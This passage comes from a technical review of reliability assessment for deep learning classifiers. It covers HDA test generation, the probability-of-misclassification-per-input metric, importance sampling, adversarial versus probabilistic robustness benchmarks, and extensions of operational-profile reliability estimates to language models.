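The authors answer some of these worries in a section on threats to validity. They defend FID as the current standard measure of similarity between sets of images, and squared error and its two alternatives as typical measures of quality. They argue that 10,000 seeds drawn from the global distribution are enough to represent the whole input space. They accept that adversarial training reduces accuracy on ordinary images, but say that HDA best balances robustness and accuracy because its examples are only just misclassified, so correcting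 them takes smaller adjustments to the model. The results for SVHN with 50,000 examples support this, since HDA's model does better than the other retrained models on both measures. The authors do not discuss the overlap between what HDA optimises and how they chose the scoring examples. They have published their code and models, so another group could rerun the experiment with a different scoring set.

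### Work by other groups

No other group appears to have published a replication of HDA or a direct comparison between it and a newer method. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (2023) describes HDA and says that distribution-aware testing finds more meaningful faults but cannot give a deterministic guarantee of safety.

Research on test generators has continued on many of the same images. Duan, Dwyer and Yang (2026), in *Latent Anchor-Driven Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks*, present LATTE, which compresses an image and moves its code part of the way towards an image of another class. LATTE generates and runs 10,000 tests on CIFAR-10 models in under ten seconds, and finds more failures than the three earlier latent-space tools in their comparison, which did not include HDA. Duan and colleagues score methods by the number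 and variety of failures, speed, and closeness to the seed. A method could score best on all of these measures with failures that no user would ever meet, so adding HDA to the comparison would not have tested Zhao's argument.

In a separate study of how to select tests for improving a model, Hu, Guo and colleagues found that retraining on the original data together with the selected tests works better than retraining on the selected tests alone. This supports the retraining method used in the HDA experiments. They also found that none of the existing selection metrics they compared performed best under every data distribution. HDA's lead might not hold under other distributions, because the seeds and the scoring examples in its experiments followed a single one.

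## From robustness scores to reliability claims, 2021–2026

The HDA experiments measured robustness, but users want to know how often the model will fail. Two months after the proposal on operational adversarial examples, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) described a way to estimate this in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*. Their measure, the probability of misclassification per input (pmi), is the chance that the model misclassifies the next input from the operational profile.

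### Adding up the cells

They divide the space of possible inputs into small cells and calculate

pmi = Σ Op_i × λ_i

where Op_i is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λ_i is the chance that the model misclassifies an input from that cell.

Suppose a sign classifier's inputs fall into only two cells, daylight photographs and night photographs. Daylight makes up 90% of use and has an error rate of 0.001, while night makes up 10% and has an error rate of 0.2. The pmi is 0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0209. The unweighted mean of the two rates is 0.1005, almost five times as high. Night photographs account for about 96% of the failures, so a developer who checked only the more common cell would miss nearly all of them. For a driver with the opposite mix of day and night use, the same model has a pmi of 0.1801.

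Zhao and colleagues first tried the method on points in a square, using data from a Siemens Mobility challenge. They divided the square into 62,500 cells, each slightly narrower than the smallest gap between points of different classes, so that each cell should have a single correct label. They estimated Op_i from the density of the data and λ_i by running the model on random points in each cell.

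Images have far too many possible cells for this. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, Zhao and his colleagues compressed the images with an autoencoder, divided the latent space into cells, and tested norm balls around images from only the most probable ones. Testing CIFAR-10 took 6.74 seconds per cell, or about 43 hours for the 23,000 cells they tested. They suggest testing enough cells to cover 99% of use and assuming that the model always fails in the rest. This cautious assumption adds 0.01 to the pmi, so nobody could use the method to show that a model fails less than once in 100 inputs.

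| Data | Test error | Unweighted cell average | pmi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens challenge | 0.0180 | 0.0030 | 0.0049 |
| Synthetic points, sparse | 0.0800 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Synthetic points, dense | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.085 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

On MNIST, weighting by the profile cuts the cell average by about two thirds, because the model does better in the more common cells. On CIFAR-10 it makes almost no difference.

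The method is also meant to give an upper confidence bound, which for the Siemens data is 0.004899. This equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the number listed as the variance, but the paper's formula uses the square root of the variance. Either the listed numbers are standard deviations, or the bound should be about 0.0088. The paper gives no bound for the two image estimates.

### The assumptions that matter most

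One of the six assumptions Zhao and colleagues list is that the dataset is a random sample from the operational profile, which they admit may not hold in practice. If it holds for the test set, the ordinary test error is already an unbiased estimate of the pmi, so the CIFAR-10 figures of 0.085 and 0.234 can't both be the failure rate in use.

Much of the gap probably comes from another assumption, that all inputs within a small region are equally likely, which makes heavy pixel noise as common as light noise. The higher figure is closer to the failure rate for a user whose camera adds such noise to every picture.

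For the points in a square, the pmi is lower than the test error, probably because of how the method finds the correct labels. Zhao and his co-authors insist on judging the model against the truth, because a classifier that answers "dogs" to every input is perfectly robust but useless. But most cells in a sparse dataset contain no labelled example. In those cells, the method uses the majority vote of the model's own predictions as the correct label, so the always-"dogs" classifier would get a perfect score.

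The paper excludes this case by assuming that the model does better than random guessing in every cell, but the method doesn't check this assumption. The results fit this explanation. The test error is almost ten times the pmi with sparse data and only about one and a half times the pmi with dense data. The paper concedes that the assumption is strong and suggests paying people to label the worst regions, once there is a way to find them.

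Dong, Huang and colleagues extended the model in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) and placed it inside a safety case, a structured argument that a whole system is safe enough. An engineer starts from the tolerable risk for a vehicle, uses fault-tree analysis to work out how much of that risk the classifier may contribute, and compares the result with the estimated pmi. They tried this on simulated underwater vehicles and a physical ground vehicle.

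### Estimating reliability from tests that seek failures

Dong and colleagues, who include all five of HDA's authors, also note that existing distribution-aware testing methods try to find as many adversarial examples as possible and do not assess reliability. Importance sampling can do both if the tester chooses inputs at random with known probabilities.

Suppose the tester of the sign classifier runs 1,000 tests on daylight photographs and 1,000 on night photographs. On average, 1 daylight test and 200 night tests fail, and the raw failure rate is 0.1005. Daylight makes up 90% of use but only 50% of the tests, so each daylight result gets a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. Each night result gets 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The corrected estimate is

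(1 × 1.8 + 200 × 0.2) / 2,000 = 0.0209

which is the true pmi. If the tester had drawn all 2,000 photographs from the profile, about 42 would have failed, and the typical error of the estimate would have been twice as large. In this case the tester finds almost five times as many failures and also gets a better measurement.

Guerriero, Pietrantuono and Russo, whose work the 2021 proposal cited, published such a method for neural networks. According to Zhao and colleagues, it exposes as many misclassifications as possible and still gives an unbiased estimate.

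Reweighting cannot correct for parts of the input space that the tester left out. If the tester skipped night photographs, the estimate would be 0.0009, about 23 times too low. Reweighting also becomes unstable when a few results carry very large weights. HDA cannot use it in its current form because HDA takes only the k highest-ranked seeds, leaving the rest no chance of selection, and its genetic algorithm produces images with unknown sampling probabilities. Drawing seeds at random with unequal weights, as the 2021 proposal suggested, would fix the seed selection but not the genetic search.

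### The case for the worst case

If a single perturbation makes a model fail on an image, the model is not adversarially robust there, but its probabilistic robustness may barely drop. In his 2025 guide, Zhao links adversarial robustness to security, and probabilistic robustness to reliability and safety. He argues that worst-case tests are often unnecessary in benign settings, where it is enough to keep the risk below an acceptable level.

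This reasoning doesn't hold when someone is trying to make the model fail. An attacker who has found one failing image can submit it repeatedly, however rare it is in ordinary use. Fixing the most frequent failures doesn't help much, because the attacker can use a rarer one.

Tests with random noise give little warning of this. Wang and colleagues tested ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 16/255 (about 6% of the brightness range) to each pixel value. Of the images it classified correctly without these changes, it still got 97% right under uniform random noise but none under AutoAttack.

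Worst-case robustness is useful even without an attacker. If no perturbation in the ball causes a failure, no distribution of noise within the ball can cause one, so the tester doesn't need to know what the noise is like. But models hardly ever reach this standard. Dong and colleagues point out that perfect worst-case robustness requires a model to withstand every perturbation of every input. When nearly every model fails a test, testers learn little from it about which one would fail its users less often. Worst-case testing is still necessary for a system that attackers have a reason to target, and a low pmi cannot replace it.

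### When nobody knows the noise

Probabilistic robustness depends on the distribution of the perturbations, and researchers have usually assumed a simple one, such as uniform noise. Wang and colleagues instead take a whole set of admissible distributions and look for the one under which the model does worst. They call the result non-parametric probabilistic robustness and prove that

adversarial ≤ non-parametric ≤ ordinary probabilistic robustness

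for any ordinary distribution in the set. The minimum over a set cannot be higher than the value for one of its members, and an average over perturbations cannot be worse than the single worst perturbation. If the set includes distributions that always produce the same perturbation, non-parametric robustness equals adversarial robustness. The tester no longer has to know the distribution, but still has to decide which distributions are plausible.

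The minimum is estimated by training a small network to generate noise that fools the classifier as often as possible. The noise comes from a mixture of bell curves, whose shape can depend on the image and its correct label. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, the estimate was 76%, compared with 97% for uniform noise and 0% for AutoAttack.

They describe this as a conservative lower bound on the model's robustness, but the search may miss the true minimum. On the same classifier, noise that depended only on the label reduced robustness to 65%. Noise that can depend on both the image and the label includes label-only noise as a special case, so its true minimum is no higher than 65%. The 76% reported for it is therefore too high, and testers should treat such figures as upper bounds on the minimum.

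### Does adversarial training help with random noise?

*PRBench*, a benchmark by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) that appeared at a conference in 2026, compared 13 training methods across 229 models. It found that adversarial training improves both kinds of robustness, so developers may not have to choose between them. Adversarial training usually raises probabilistic robustness by more than training on random noise does, and training on random noise leaves models almost defenceless against strong attacks.

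Their figures for probabilistic robustness count only images that the model classified correctly before the noise was added, so they leave out errors on unaltered images, which users also encounter. Multiplying this robustness by the accuracy on unaltered images gives a rough estimate of how often the model is right overall. The table gives this estimate for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with uniform noise of up to 0.03 or 0.12 per pixel value.

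| Training | Accuracy without noise | Robustness, noise 0.03 | Right overall, noise 0.03 | Robustness, noise 0.12 | Right overall, noise 0.12 | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 97.6% | 92.6% | 47.1% | 44.6% | 0% |
| Uniform random noise | 94.2% | 99.1% | 93.3% | 70.5% | 66.4% | 0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.8% | 99.6% | 83.5% | 94.9% | 79.5% | 46.3% |
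| AT-PR | 86.4% | 99.7% | 86.1% | 95.5% | 82.4% | 44.0% |

With light noise, the PGD-trained model has a better robustness score than the standard model but fails in about 16% of cases, compared with 7%. With heavy noise, the PGD-trained model fails far less often than the standard one. Zhang and colleagues suggest that separate training methods for probabilistic robustness may have little practical use. That doesn't follow for a developer whose users mostly work with clean images. HDA's retraining results showed a similar loss of ordinary accuracy.

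AT-PR comes from an idea in Zhao's 2025 guide. Standard adversarial training looks for the perturbation that produces the largest error, whereas AT-PR looks for the adversarial example with the widest region of failures around it. Removing a wide region should prevent more random failures. AT-PR gives better results than PGD training on most measures here, but takes about five times as long.

Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, use less computation by giving the most extreme adversarial examples less weight in training. They report consistent gains in probabilistic robustness.

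### From images to language models

The same questions arise for large language models. In *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues define a model's reliability as the probability that it completes a given number of future tasks without failure, when the tasks are drawn independently from an operational profile. Their method, HIP-LLM, groups tasks into domains such as coding and law, and subdomains such as Python and C++. It estimates the success rate in each subdomain and weights these rates by expected use.

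When a subdomain has few test results, the method uses evidence from other subdomains in the same domain. It also calculates the result for a range of prior beliefs rather than a single set, and gives the highest and lowest answers.

In the HIP-LLM experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. Suppose 90% of one user's tasks resemble the easier test and the rest resemble the harder one, while another user has the opposite mix. The expected success rates are about 87% for the first user and 59% for the second. Their chances of getting ten correct results in a row are about 26% and 0.5%. These mixes are invented, and the ones used in the experiments were also illustrative. Nobody had measured how GPT-4o's users divide their reading tasks.

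In his November 2026 paper, Zhao argues more generally that reliability is specific to a particular group of users and a particular use. He compares difficult benchmarks to debug testing because their designers choose tasks that expose weaknesses. A benchmark can still support a reliability claim if somebody shows that its tasks match the intended use. Covering many kinds of task is not enough, because users do not encounter them all equally often.

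Zhao keeps the two-level structure of the work on images. The profile records how often each kind of request occurs, and a local distribution describes the ways users might word or format it. He cites Sclar and colleagues, who found that reformatting a prompt without changing its meaning could shift the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an older open model, by up to 76 percentage points. For images, r-separation gives some assurance that a small change preserves the correct answer, but text has no equivalent, since changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request. Zhao therefore warns that two requests with close numerical representations may not mean the same thing.

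His main example is a customer-support model that handles billing disputes. The company will accept the model only if it can be 95% confident that fewer than 2.5% of conversations end in a serious failure. The failure rate in testing is 1.8%, but the upper confidence bound is 2.9%, so the company would not accept the model. All these numbers are hypothetical. If the observed rate stayed at 1.8%, the company would need well over 1,000 independent conversations to bring the bound below 2.5%, and more if the conversations share customers or incidents.

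### The limits Zhao sets

Zhao says that a low average failure rate does not establish safety or security. Safety also depends on how much harm each failure does, which records of use often omit. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a safety monitor whose log records each failure but not whether it was a false alarm or a missed hazard. They show that such data can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions even when the assessor tries to be conservative. For security, Zhao accepts that attackers adapt to defences and need not follow any operational profile, so he recommends separate adversarial testing.

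He also excludes AI agents, which carry out many steps and use tools. One action can change the conditions for the next, and an agent can do damage on the way to a correct final answer. HIP-LLM has a similar limit because it assumes every task starts in a fresh session. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues extended HIP-LLM to systems of several models in *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026). They had three models read the official hazard statements for nine chemicals and combined their answers by majority vote. The estimated failure probability was 3.6–6.2% for the vote and 0.05–3.6% for the best model alone, partly because the two weaker models could outvote the best one. With only nine chemicals and an assumed profile, the study could not establish which option was more reliable.

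Some parts of an assessment may be impossible to estimate from the available data, for example when a group of users is small or privacy rules restrict access to their conversations. Zhao says the assessor should then report a cautious bound or state that the evidence does not support the claim. He presents the framework as a research agenda and says nobody has validated it as a whole. Validation would mean comparing its predictions with failures in later use, and checking in controlled studies with known risks that its confidence intervals contain the true risk as often as they should.
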